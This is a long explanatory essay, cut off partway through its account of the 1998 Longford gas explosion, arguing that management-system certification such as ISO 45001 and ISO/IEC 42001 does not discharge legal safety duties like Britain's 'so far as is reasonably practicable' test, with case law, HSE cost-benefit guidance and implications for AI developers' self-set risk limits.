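# Why safety certification does not discharge general legal safety duties, and what this means for AI developers

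## What does a safety certificate certify, and who sets the acceptable level of risk?

In safety certification, an outside body examines how an organisation manages safety and issues a certificate if the arrangements conform to a published standard. Companies seek certificates partly because customers ask for them and partly because a certificate is a convenient way to show that someone independent has examined their arrangements.

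General safety law applies at all times, whatever standards, certificates or plans an organisation has adopted. A British employer must reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP), which means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In Britain, the United States and many other countries, negligence law requires people and firms to take reasonable care not to injure others. A firm can therefore breach these duties while holding a valid certificate. This matters for AI developers because they have largely set their own limits for the most serious risks of their products.

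### Management-system standards

A product standard specifies the properties a product must have, such as the impact a helmet must withstand. A management-system standard covers how an organisation plans, runs, checks and improves its handling of a subject. The international management-system standard for workplace safety is ISO 45001, *Occupational health and safety management systems* (2018), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. An organisation that adopts ISO 45001 writes a safety policy, consults its workers, identifies hazards, assesses the risks, tracks its legal obligations, puts controls in place, prepares for emergencies, audits itself, investigates incidents and corrects what went wrong.

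A bakery and an oil refinery can both use ISO 45001, a standard for occupational health and safety (OH&S) management systems, only because it contains no figure for how safe either has to be. According to its scope statement, the standard "does not state specific criteria for OH&S performance", and the organisation also decides how to design its system.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the counterpart for AI. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023. India adopted it unchanged, so the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) gives the international wording. The standard requires senior management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must set objectives, which should be measurable "if practicable", and define a method of risk assessment that gives consistent results when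 staff repeat it. The assessment must cover consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the organisation, and a separate impact assessment must consider foreseeable misuse.

The organisation then chooses its controls and compares them with an annex that lists 38, including event logs, data-quality requirements and a channel for staff to report concerns. None of the 38 is compulsory in itself. The organisation may design other controls, and may leave out a listed one if it records a justification in a document called the statement of applicability. It then monitors whether the controls work, runs internal audits, has senior managers review the results and fixes the failures it finds.

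### What the auditor looks at

Certification bodies, many of them private companies that charge the applicant, issue the certificates. Accreditation bodies, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, check that the certifiers are competent. The International Accreditation Forum, an association through which accreditation bodies evaluate one another, publishes the rules for workplace-safety audits in *Application of ISO/IEC 17021-1 for the Certification of Occupational Health and Safety* (2023).

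Under those rules, an applicant first tells the certifier its key hazards, its main hazardous materials and the safety laws that apply to it. The audit team must interview the managers who are legally responsible for safety, the workers' safety representatives, the people who monitor employees' health, such as doctors or nurses, and a mix of managers, permanent staff and temporary staff. If a company has many sites, the auditors may visit a sample, but only if the sites do the same kind of work with the same kinds of risk. In the main visit, as one certifier describes it in *ISO 45001 Certification Audits*, the auditors test a sample of the processes in scope, record how the system meets the standard and report any non-compliance. Surveillance visits follow over a cycle that normally lasts three years. If a serious accident happens during the cycle, the company must tell the certifier without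 delay. The certifier may then carry out a special audit, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system seriously failed.

Auditors check legal compliance mostly through the management system. They want to see that the company knows which laws apply to it, checks its own conduct against them and deals with breaches. An auditor who finds a breach must inform the company at once. The International Accreditation Forum concedes that certification "is not a guarantee of legal compliance", though it also calls certification a proven and efficient tool for achieving compliance. The concession deserves more weight than the praise because accreditation is the business of the forum's members. They also admit that auditors quite often spend too much of their time on paperwork in the office and risk missing poor performance on the ground.

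ERM CVS, a certifier, is similarly modest in its page for prospective customers, *ISO 45001 Certification Occupational Health and Safety Management System*. It says certification confirms that a system is in place and working effectively at the time of the audit, not that accidents will stop.

Certification to the AI standard works the same way. It is voluntary, and accredited bodies carry it out. A certificate typically lasts three years, with an annual audit, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of AI governance standards and laws.

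### Who decides how much AI risk is acceptable

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation that creates the risk also decides how much risk is acceptable. Clause 6.1.1 says it "shall establish and maintain AI risk criteria", and one purpose of the criteria is "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks". The clause gives no numerical limit, lists no outcomes that are always unacceptable, and does not require an outside body to approve the choice. A note refers the organisation to two guidance standards for help in deciding how much risk to take on. Its staff later compare the results of each risk assessment with the criteria. Under clause 6.1.3, its designated managers approve the plan for dealing with the risks and accept the residual risk, which is the risk left once the controls are in place.

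A company's freedom to set its own acceptable level of risk has limits. Under the guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, an AI policy should take account of legal requirements and the effect on interested parties, as well as business strategy and the organisation's own appetite for risk. A company that declared every risk acceptable would presumably fail its audit, because it would have no criterion for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. That still leaves companies many options between accepting every risk and setting a strict limit.

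Suppose two companies sell the same medical-information chatbot, and each finds that it gives a dangerous answer to about one health question in 2,000. One company set its limit at one in 10,000, so it has to add controls, while the other set its limit at one in 1,000, so its managers may accept the risk as it stands. If both keep proper records, follow their own procedures and obtain the right signatures, an auditor could certify both.

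It is reasonable for the standard not to set a figure, since any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply it, from a hospital to a games studio, and no single limit would suit them all. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* interprets the standard as requiring the definition of unacceptable risk to come from context, contract or, in the European Union, law. But a reader who sees only the certificate cannot tell where the limit lies.

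European standards bodies have so far made the same choice in a standard aimed at products. In May 2026 they released a draft on risk management for comment, meant to support the EU's AI Act. The draft, as reproduced in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, requires providers of AI systems to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels.

AI companies have begun to obtain these certificates. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced on 13 January 2025 that Schellman Compliance, an accredited certifier, had certified it to ISO/IEC 42001, and described itself as one of the first frontier AI laboratories to be certified. The business-software company ServiceNow followed in December 2025, as its general counsel reported in *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system* (Elmer, 2025). Anthropic called its certificate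 independent validation that it had implemented a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. That fairly describes what such an audit covers, but it means only that the framework exists and operates, not that Anthropic tolerates the right amount of risk.

### Frontier AI frameworks

Developers of the most capable models, usually called frontier models, also set limits for themselves in published documents called frontier AI frameworks. A framework states the developer's risk thresholds and the safeguards it will apply when a model reaches them. A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk at which the developer says it will add safeguards, delay or stop. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Most frameworks began as voluntary commitments, but some statutes now require the largest developers to publish one.

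OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model can reach it, for example, by finding previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and building working attacks on them, using software tools but no human help. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place at that level during development, not only before release.

A threshold of this sort is public and fairly specific, so outsiders can argue about it. They often cannot do that with risk criteria under ISO/IEC 42001, which may be kept internal. Still, the developer writes the threshold and can change it. Anthropic's announcement of its certificate, for example, mentioned a recent update to its Responsible Scaling Policy. A developer could also adopt its published thresholds as its risk criteria under ISO/IEC 42001, and the auditor would then have reason to check that staff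 applied them. Anthropic described the certification as building on its existing work, including the policy, but did not claim that Schellman had judged the policy's thresholds.

### Following the system, choosing the limit, obeying the law

Suppose a customer of the second chatbot company, which has the looser limit, takes a fatal dose of medicine on the chatbot's advice. Investigators could ask whether the company followed its own system, whether one dangerous answer in 1,000 was a good limit, or whether the company did everything the law requires.

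The certificate is evidence of whether the company followed its system, but it covers only what the auditors sampled and when they sampled it. It offers little evidence of whether the limit is a good one, because the auditors had no outside figure to compare it with. That is a question for medicine, engineering and public policy. Regulators and courts decide whether the company complied with the law, and their decision may depend on facts the auditors never needed. For example, perhaps the company could have halved the number of dangerous answers with a cheap filter. Its managers had no reason under their own criteria to fit one, because the risk was already within the limit, but leaving it out could still breach a duty to take every reasonably practicable precaution.

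Regulators distinguish conformity with ISO 45001 from compliance with the law. WorkSafe New Zealand, the country's workplace safety regulator, warns that the standard does not specifically reflect all the duties in the Health and Safety at Work Act 2015, and that conforming to it "does not equal compliance with the law". A company could therefore satisfy every clause and still miss a legal duty. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, says in *ISO 45001 health and safety management standard* that the standard goes beyond the law in some respects, so a company could also fail an audit while fully obeying the law. HSE also reminds organisations that bring in outside help with the standard that they remain legally responsible for the day-to-day control of risk.

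The same is true for AI. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems, not a technical specification for individual AI systems, so certification does not automatically mean compliance with the AI Act. Clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 refers to guidance standards, including ISO/IEC 23894. The British Standards Institution states in its edition of that standard, *BS EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), that compliance cannot confer immunity from legal obligations.

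### Liability, proof, minimum and ceiling

"Did the company break the law?" can mean several things, and one accident may raise them all.

Criminal liability is responsibility for an offence. The state prosecutes and must normally prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. The court can impose a fine or, on an individual, a prison sentence. Civil liability here means responsibility to another person for harm. The injured person sues, usually for compensation, and has to show only that the claim is more likely than not to be true. Negligence is one such claim.

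Regulatory liability is responsibility to a public agency that administers a set of rules. Depending on its powers, the agency may order improvements, halt an activity, withdraw a licence or impose a financial penalty, and it can often act before anyone is hurt. Regulatory liability can overlap with criminal liability. For example, HSE can both serve a notice on an employer whose machine is dangerous and prosecute the employer.

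The side that bears the burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The accuser normally bears it, but a legislature can shift it. The British health and safety statute does so on one important point, by requiring an accused employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. A certificate's value in a dispute depends partly on which side bears the burden.

A legal minimum is a level of conduct below which a person is in breach, but meeting it may not be enough. For example, a driver who passes a school at the speed limit in thick fog may still be driving carelessly. A legal ceiling is the most that the law requires. If the speed limit were a ceiling, nobody could fault that driver for going too fast. A standard becomes a ceiling only when a rule of law makes proof that the firm met it end the legal inquiry. ISO and the certifiers cannot give their standards that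 effect. They also cannot turn them into legal minimums, because, as WorkSafe New Zealand points out, standards are mandatory only where legislation makes them so.

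## What does the duty to act "so far as is reasonably practicable" require?

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 is the main workplace safety statute in Great Britain. Earlier statutes had mostly set detailed rules for particular kinds of workplace, such as mines and factories. The 1974 Act added a few general duties that apply to almost every employer. Like the management-system standards, it contains no figure for acceptable risk, but it does not let employers choose one. They must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost far too much for the risk it would remove.

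### Duties to workers and to the public

Section 2 requires every employer to ensure its employees' health, safety and welfare at work, so far as is reasonably practicable. It lists some of what this involves: safe machinery and ways of working, safe handling of substances, training and supervision, and a workplace that people can enter and leave safely.

Employers owe a similar duty to people who do not work for them. Under section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an employer must, so far as is reasonably practicable, run its business without exposing non-employees who may be affected by it to risks to their health or safety. The duty covers, for example, contractors, visitors and the neighbours of a chemical works. It is less clear how far it protects the users of an AI system.

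An employer can break these duties without hurting anyone. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the trustees of the Science Museum in London, whose cooling towers contained the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. The court held that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger, as HSE notes in its guidance to inspectors. But in *R v Chargot* Lord Hope described the Act as aimed at material risks that any reasonable person would appreciate and guard against.

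Breaching either section is a crime. The court can impose an unlimited fine, and since 2009 has been able to imprison a convicted individual for up to two years, as Elliott and Appleby explain in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*.

The prosecution has to prove that the employer exposed somebody to a risk. Section 40 of the Act then requires the employer to prove that it was "not reasonably practicable to do more than was in fact done". The employer has to prove this only on the balance of probabilities, but it loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

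Placing this burden on the defendant is unusual in criminal law, and people objected early. In February 1975 an MP, Mr Skeet, asked the government to put it back on the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, reasoning that defendants would already have considered, as part of their duty, what they could practicably do to protect people (Hansard, 1975). An employer that had done this would have a record of it to use as evidence. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that the arrangement was compatible with the presumption of innocence.

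Section 40 makes a certificate a weak answer on its own, because the employer has to prove something about the precautions it left out.

### Edwards v National Coal Board

The Act does not define "reasonably practicable". The usual definition comes from a civil claim that the Court of Appeal decided in 1949, 25 years before Parliament passed the Act.

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in South Wales, was walking along an underground roadway when a large part of its side fell on him and killed him. The side was hard fireclay, with no timber or lining to support it. It gave way along a "glassy slant", a shiny, slippery surface that does not bind with the material next to it.

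The Coal Mines Act 1911 imposed an absolute duty on a mine's owner to secure the roof and walls of its roadways. *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case note by the legal-advice charity CASCAIDr, explains that the owner could escape civil liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable. The court therefore had to decide what "reasonably practicable" meant.

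In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith held that what is reasonably practicable is narrower than what is physically possible. He said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and should do so before the accident. The owner escapes liability if it shows "a gross disproportion between them – the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice", a test that later arguments on the subject have drawn on. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

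The National Coal Board lost because it had the burden of proof and brought little evidence about either the risk or the cost of reducing it. Asquith acknowledged the lack of evidence, and Elliott and Appleby conclude that the court never used the gross disproportion test to reach its decision. That seems right. The judges did not have to say whether a precaution costing twice or ten times as much as its benefit would have been excessive.

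### Does the disproportion have to be gross?

The House of Lords, then the highest court, considered the same phrase five years later in *Marshall v Gotham*. A mine roof had fallen because of slickenside, a smooth, polished surface within the rock. Regulations required the company to make the roof secure "so far as may be reasonably practicable". According to the ICLR law report, *Marshall Appellant; and Gotham Co. Ld. Respondents* (1954), the company relied on a system of tapping the roof and had not propped it. The judges held that the company had done enough.

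None of them used the words "gross disproportion", although two referred to Asquith's judgment and Lord Tucker had sat with him in *Edwards*. Lord Oaksey considered whether the time, trouble and expense of the precautions were "disproportionate to the risk involved". Lord Reid thought an employer must take a practicable precaution unless doing so would be unreasonable in all the circumstances.

Three of the judges preferred an older case, *Coltness Iron Co v Sharp* (1938), to the wording in *Edwards*. In *Coltness*, dangerous machinery in a mine had been left uncovered for a few minutes because nobody could repair it otherwise. The extract in *Health and Safety* (2018), an index of court decisions, shows that Lord Atkin stressed how short the exposure was and that only the repairer was likely to be near.

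*Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990) settled how likelihood affects what is reasonably practicable. A contractor's worker had died in a flash fire beneath a paint-spray booth at a car factory, after cleaners used a highly flammable thinner against instructions. The prosecution relied on section 4 of the 1974 Act, which covers people who control premises where others work. Lord Goff held that a court must weigh how likely the risk is to materialise against the means of eliminating it, including their cost. The House of Lords found for the company. An employer may therefore spend less on preventing a very unlikely accident, although one that would kill many people can still justify a large sum.

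The argument over "gross" arose again in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a claim for hearing loss under the Factories Act 1961, which also used the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable". Lord Mance, who gave the leading judgment for a majority of three to two, called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". The dissenting judges kept it. O'Leary, in *Factory fit*, reads the majority as requiring some disproportion, but not a gross one. Later that year the Court of Appeal treated *Baker* as relevant to sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act but did not say how great the disproportion must be.

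Elliott and Appleby go further than Lord Mance. They argue that a crime should require a worse lapse than a civil wrong, and suggest convicting employers only for omitting precautions that cost less than about a third of the value of the harm prevented. They reason partly that the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but section 40 weakens this argument because under it the prosecution does not have to prove that a further precaution was reasonable. They make a stronger point that the word "gross" comes from one judge's phrase in a case whose outcome did not depend on it.

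HSE still applies the stricter test but accepts that the courts make the final decision. An employer that relies on Lord Mance's reading may win in court, but its inspector will probably challenge that reading first.

### How HSE applies the test

HSE staff first ask whether the employer follows relevant good practice, and rarely start by calculating risk against cost. Good practice means "those standards for controlling risk" that HSE has judged to satisfy the law when an employer applies them properly to a suitable case. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) lists its sources: approved codes of practice, which have a special status in court, HSE's own guidance, standards from bodies such as ISO, trade guidance, and sometimes established but unwritten practice. For ordinary hazards, this first check is usually enough to decide whether the employer has complied,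 because whoever developed the practice has already weighed the risk and the cost.

HSE warns employers not to assume that a practice reduces risk as far as the law requires just because their whole industry follows it. New technology can also make good practice out of date. But in *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE tells its new staff that a high standard does not become compulsory just because a few employers have adopted it. A company may even relax a strict standard that it set for itself, provided that it still does what the law requires. A company's own criteria are therefore weak evidence of what the law requires, whether they are strict or lenient.

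Good practice may not fully cover a complex plant or a new technology. The employer should then follow whatever does apply and look for further measures to reduce the risk. HSE presumes that the employer will adopt each measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Employers can often judge this by common sense, without a calculation, as when a cheap measure removes a serious danger.

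In closer cases the employer can use cost-benefit analysis, which expresses both the sacrifice and the harm prevented in money. HSE lets the employer count the cost of installing and running the measure, and of any shutdown needed solely to fit it, but requires it to deduct savings such as lower repair bills. The employer cannot argue that it is unable to afford the measure, because HSE disregards the company's size and finances. The Court of Appeal took the same view in *R v Howe* (1999), reasoning that workers at small firms would otherwise face greater danger. The benefits side of the analysis must include all the deaths, injuries and illnesses that the measure would prevent, among the public as well as the workforce.

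According to HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a CBA cannot justify an intolerable risk or a breach of a specific statutory duty. An employer also cannot use a CBA to avoid relevant good practice, unless the employer has an alternative that is clearly at least as effective.

The employer divides the cost of the measure by the value of the harm prevented and compares the result with a disproportion factor, the multiple beyond which a cost counts as grossly disproportionate. HSE has no formula for this factor. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for inspectors of major-hazard sites, is the closest it has, and it ties the factor to how dangerous the situation already is. Following a framework in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, it sorts risks into three regions: unacceptable, tolerable only if the employer has reduced them as low as reasonably practicable,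 and "broadly acceptable". For workers, HSE's guideline boundaries for the middle region are a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 at the top and 1 in a million at the bottom.

The factor is at least 1, and possibly at least 2, near the bottom boundary, and at least 10 at the top. Inspectors use their judgment in between.

In an example from HSE's checklist, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion is about 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Multiplying the number of each type of casualty by HSE's 2003 value for preventing it, then by the yearly chance and by 25, gives a total benefit of £9,283 for removing the risk. HSE considers it unlikely that a company would have to spend more than 10 times the benefit, so this company might reasonably have to spend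 up to about £93,000.

That sum is small for preventing 20 deaths only because the explosion is so improbable. In its introduction for new staff, however, HSE calls it obviously proportionate to spend £1m to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people. At the frequency in the checklist, preventing those deaths would be worth about £50,000 over 25 years, and even ten times that amount is only half of £1m, so HSE must have had a more likely explosion in mind.

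The test of what is reasonably practicable depends heavily on an estimate of probability that may be badly wrong. HSE accepts that estimates of how often a major accident will happen can be out by a factor of ten or more, and it expects the employer to test whether its conclusion holds under different assumptions. Where an accident could do great harm, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operating practice than to arguments that failure is improbable.

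### A guard that the company's own limit does not call for

Suppose a manufacturer decides to accept a yearly risk of death of up to 1 in 10,000 for each worker. One of its plants exposes ten workers to a risk of 1 in 20,000 each, so it meets the limit. An engineer then proposes a guard that would halve the risk and last ten years. Specific regulations already cover many machine guards, so assume that neither they nor recognised good practice call for this one.

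The guard would remove a yearly risk of 1 in 40,000 from each worker. Over ten workers and ten years the benefit is:

10 × 10 × 1/40,000 = 0.0025 expected deaths prevented

At a round £2m for each death prevented, the benefit is worth £5,000. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* now puts the total cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, which raises the benefit to £5,660.

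If the guard costs £4,000, the company should fit it. The cost is lower than the benefit, so it is not disproportionate in any sense, and the dispute over "gross" makes no difference. Under Elliott and Appleby's proposal, leaving out the guard would not be a crime, because the guard costs more than a third of £5,660 (just under £1,900). As the law stands, the company would struggle to discharge its burden under section 40 if it left the guard out.

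At £100,000 the guard would cost nearly 18 times the benefit. HSE's inspectors use a factor of at least 10 at the top of the tolerable range, and a risk of 1 in 20,000 is well below the top, so the company probably does not have to buy it. At £30,000 the guard would cost a little over five times the benefit, and whether the company has to buy it would depend on how the inspector and the court see the circumstances.

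The company should be cautious about even the £100,000 result, because the calculation counts only deaths. A guard that prevents a fatal accident will probably prevent broken arms as well. HSE values a non-fatal injury that keeps someone off work for seven days or more at £45,600. If the guard would also prevent one such injury in ten years, its benefit rises to £51,260. The £100,000 price is then less than twice the benefit, so on HSE's approach the company would have to fit the guard.

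The company's limit of 1 in 10,000 is not used in these sums. If the company had chosen 1 in 30,000, the plant would have failed the company's own test and the managers would have had that reason to act, but the legal answer would be the same. The limit can do harm if the managers see that the plant passes and so never work out that a £4,000 guard could make it twice as safe.

### Is a risk target the wrong test?

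Some Australian engineers, notably Richard Robinson and Gaye Francis of the Melbourne consultancy R2A, have made this a general objection to risk targets. Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act also requires businesses to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable. Under the Act, a business must consider the likelihood of the hazard, the harm it could do, what the business knows or ought to know, which ways of reducing the risk are available and suitable, and finally whether their cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

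The engineers Robinson and Francis argue that a company that calculates a risk, compares it with a target and stops has applied a test that is not in the statute. They think it should start with the possible precautions and have a good reason for each one it rejects. After a death, lawyers will point to the precaution that would have prevented it, and if that precaution was cheap, an earlier calculation that the death was unlikely will be little help. For this reason Robinson and Francis also distinguish SFAIRP from ALARP, which in their view has in practice come to mean reaching a tolerable level of risk.

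HSE, which does use tolerability limits, maintains that the two phrases call for the same test. It argues that an employer does not satisfy the duty merely by keeping a risk below a limit. The upper limit identifies risks that no saving can justify, and a risk's place below it affects how much the employer must spend and how rigorous its reasoning must be. Limits also help a regulator decide where to send its inspectors. HSE may choose not to pursue an employer whose risk is already broadly acceptable if only a small improvement is possible, but its guidance states that even then "the legal duty to reduce risks ALARP remains".

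The two camps disagree about the law less than they seem to. Both would tell the manufacturer to buy the £4,000 guard. The engineers are right that meeting a target does not settle whether the duty has been met. But the legal test includes the probability of harm, which they distrust, as Lord Goff held in *Austin Rover* and as the Australian statute provides. Without considering that probability, nobody could explain why £4,000 is a reasonable price for the guard and £100,000 may not be.

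They have a better case about how people use limits. In its guidance for major-hazard sites, HSE tells employers to adopt measures that are reasonably practicable "or are necessary to reduce risks to a broadly acceptable level". A busy manager could easily take that as permission to stop reducing risks once they reach that level, even though HSE says elsewhere that the duty continues.

In *Baker*, a 1972 government code that recommended a noise limit of 90 decibels protected employers. Mrs Baker had worked in noise of between 85 and 90 decibels. The summary in the UK Supreme Court's *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011) describes the code as official and clear guidance on which a reasonable employer could rely until the late 1980s. Average employers were not liable for noise in that range before 1990. Two companies that understood the danger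 sooner were potentially liable from the beginning of 1985, although they had the same code. If an employer that knows of a danger can lose the protection of an official limit, a company that discovers a danger within a limit it set itself has even less protection.

### The European challenge and the complaint about cost

The European Commission thought the British test demanded too little. In Case C-127/05 it asked the European Court of Justice to rule that the United Kingdom had failed to implement the 1989 framework directive on workers' safety and health. The directive requires employers to ensure the safety and health of workers in every aspect related to their work. Member states may relieve employers of responsibility for unforeseeable circumstances beyond their control, and for exceptional events whose consequences they could not have avoided even with all due care. The Commission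 argued that these were the only permissible excuses, and that British law had added another by letting employers avoid responsibility if they showed that a precaution cost too much.

The court dismissed the case in June 2007. It held that the directive did not oblige member states to make employers liable without fault for every accident. It also found that the Commission had not proved that the British wording made the duty itself too weak. The United Kingdom therefore kept its test, though the court did not endorse it. The directive concerned workers, so the case did not affect the duty to the public under section 3.

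The Commission's underlying complaint was that the test lets cost excuse harm, and the ruling could not change the fact that it does. If an employer leaves out a precaution whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and someone later dies because it was missing, the employer has committed no offence. HSE calls this "an uncomfortable thought" and replies that the only way to eliminate the risk of an activity entirely is to stop the activity.

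The complaint is strongest when one party saves the money and another bears the risk, as when a factory endangers its neighbours. The employer also makes the first estimate of the cost and the risk, and has an interest in putting the cost high and the probability of harm low. The main legal protection against this is the burden of proof, because an employer that wants to rely on cost has to produce its figures and persuade a court that they are right. The National Coal Board lost *Edwards* because it could not do so.

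## What weight does certification carry with a safety regulator or a criminal court?

An employer accused of breaching its duties under the 1974 Act has to justify leaving out precautions. If it holds an ISO 45001 certificate, it will offer that in its defence. The certificate can help, but it is only one piece of evidence, and no rule requires an inspector or court to give it any particular weight.

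### What inspectors make of a certificate

HSE accepts that implementing ISO 45001 may help an organisation show that it complies with the law. But its inspectors "rely on a wide range of evidence and observations", not just the organisation's claim to meet the standard. An inspector who finds an unguarded press in a certified factory can act on it, whatever the auditors concluded about the factory's procedures.

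An organisation can also apply all or part of ISO 45001 to help show good management without obtaining a certificate, although it may claim to conform only if it has implemented the whole standard. HSE asks customers to consider whether a supplier needs certification or could show its competence in another way, because small firms with few formal procedures may struggle to work out what the standard requires of them. This suggests that HSE does not see certification as proof of compliance.

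WorkSafe New Zealand also does not treat conformity with the standard as compliance with the law. It says a formal system can help a business set clear objectives and control its risks methodically, but warns that a business can focus so much on the paperwork that it pays less attention to the risks. New Zealand law requires a business to engage with its workers before it introduces a formal safety management system, so a company that adopted the standard without doing this would break the law.

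HSE may recognise an ISO standard as good practice, which would give it more weight with an inspector. But HSE has to be satisfied that the practice has a clear scope and takes proper account of risk, cost and technical feasibility. The practice should also favour removing hazards and engineering them out, and rely as little as possible on procedures and protective equipment. A technical standard for a machine guard or a pressure vessel can meet these conditions, and HSE says recognised standards give equipment designers and manufacturers a realistic framework for meeting their own general duties.

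ISO 45001 fits the conditions less well. An organisation can use it to find hazards and organise its response, but it does not specify how much protection a particular press or tank needs. HSE says its advice on ISO 45001 does not cover product standards, which it still values for protecting workers and consumers.

An employer cannot avoid a recognised benchmark by declining to adopt it. The law firm Howes Percival notes in *Health and safety guidance, codes of practice, approved codes of practice* that HSE and other authorities often refer to trade associations' guidance when they take enforcement action, even against non-members. Inspectors use such guidance as a description of what competent firms do.

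### Approved codes of practice

Parliament has given codes of practice approved by HSE a special status in criminal trials. Section 16 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* allows HSE to approve codes that give practical guidance on the general duties or on safety regulations. HSE may write the code itself or approve all or part of another body's code. Before approving a code, it must consult the government departments and other bodies it considers appropriate, and then obtain the consent of the Secretary of State, the responsible minister. HSE announces its approval in a written notice that identifies the code, the date it takes effect and the legal provisions it covers.

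Under section 17, failing to follow an approved code is not an offence in itself, but it can make a prosecutor's work much easier. Suppose HSE had approved a code under which operators of cooling towers should test the water for bacteria every week, and a museum had gone two months without a test. A prosecution would run as follows:

1. The prosecution identifies the duty that it accuses the museum of breaching, here the duty to the public in section 3, and shows that HSE had approved the code for that section at the time.
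2. The court decides whether the passage on weekly tests appears relevant to the duty. If it does, the prosecution can use it in evidence.
3. The prosecution proves that the museum did not carry out the tests.
4. The court then takes as proved any matter that the prosecution would otherwise have had to prove and to which the passage is relevant. In this case that could be the fact that the museum exposed passers-by to a risk.
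5. The museum can prevent this only by satisfying the court that it complied with the law on that matter in some other way, perhaps with an automatic disinfection system that worked at least as well.

HSE (2024) says that if a company ignores a code and cannot show that it complied with the law in another way, "a Court will find you at fault". Section 40 already requires an employer to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. An employer that ignored a code may also have to answer points that the prosecution would normally have to establish.

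The statute gives no matching protection to an employer that followed the code, because section 17 deals only with failures to observe one. HSE does say that an employer that follows an approved code will be doing enough to comply with the law on the specific matters the code covers. It says only that following its ordinary guidance will "normally" be enough. Employers can reasonably rely on these statements, since HSE brings many of the prosecutions, but even the stronger one does not extend to matters outside the code. A museum that tested its water every week would still have to deal with a loose panel on the tower.

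A private certificate has no such effect. The certifier is not HSE, no minister has consented to its decision, and no notice links the clauses of ISO 45001 to particular duties in the Act. The court does not take anything as proved against a company because it departed from the standard, or in its favour because it holds a certificate. The company can put the certificate and audit reports in evidence, and the court will decide how much weight they carry for the risk in question.

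HSE could use section 16 to approve an outside body's code, which would give the code this status. ISO 45001 would be an awkward candidate because a prosecutor can prove that somebody missed a weekly water test much more easily than that somebody's process for reviewing risks was inadequate.

### When an employer knows that a standard is inadequate

In the United States, an employer can comply with a compulsory government standard and still break the law. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to obey specific standards issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The Act's general duty clause, section 5(a)(1), also requires every employer to provide a workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are causing or are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Under an OSHA regulation, complying with a specific standard normally satisfies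 the general duty as well, but only for the conditions that the standard covers.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered the limits of that protection in *UAW v General Dynamics* (1987). The company made army tanks, and its workers used a freon solvent inside them, where the vapour could build up. A specific standard already limited exposure to the solvent, so the company argued that the general duty did not apply. The court disagreed and held that an employer must take whatever further measures the Act requires if it knows that the standard will not adequately protect its workers from the hazard, or that conditions at its own site make the standard inadequate.

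An employer with no reason to doubt the standard can still rely on it, so the American rule depends on what the employer knew, as did the British noise case *Baker v Quantum Clothing*. ISO 45001 requires a company to look for hazards, investigate incidents and keep records, and those records may later prove that it knew about the danger. The company is better off knowing about a hazard if it acts on what it finds, but if it does nothing, its records are evidence against it.

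### The Longford gas explosion

When Esso Australia's gas plant at Longford, Victoria, exploded on 25 September 1998, the company had a safety management system that many in the industry considered world class. Exxon, its American parent, had developed the framework, called the Operations Integrity Management System (OIMS), after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989. Its 11 elements included risk assessment, training, operating procedures, changes to the plant or organisation, incident investigation and regular assessment of the system itself. ISO 45001 covers many of the same topics.

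An external team assessed Esso in March and April 1998, about six months before the explosion. It concluded that Esso had successfully applied OIMS, Exxon's own framework, and that Esso's managers were closely involved. An assessment against a company's own framework differs from an audit against a published standard. But like a certified company, Esso had a comprehensive written system and a recent favourable report from external assessors.

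The plant's oldest unit, Gas Plant 1, opened in 1969. It used chilled oil to absorb the heavier hydrocarbons from natural gas, and hot oil to warm the mixture again further along. The Coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery* describes how the accident happened. At about 8.30 am the pumps that circulated the oil shut down, and the operators could not get them running properly again for hours. Cold liquid kept flowing through a heat exchanger called GP905, which normally ran at about 100°C. The exchanger cooled to about −48°C, which made its steel brittle, and ice formed on the outside.

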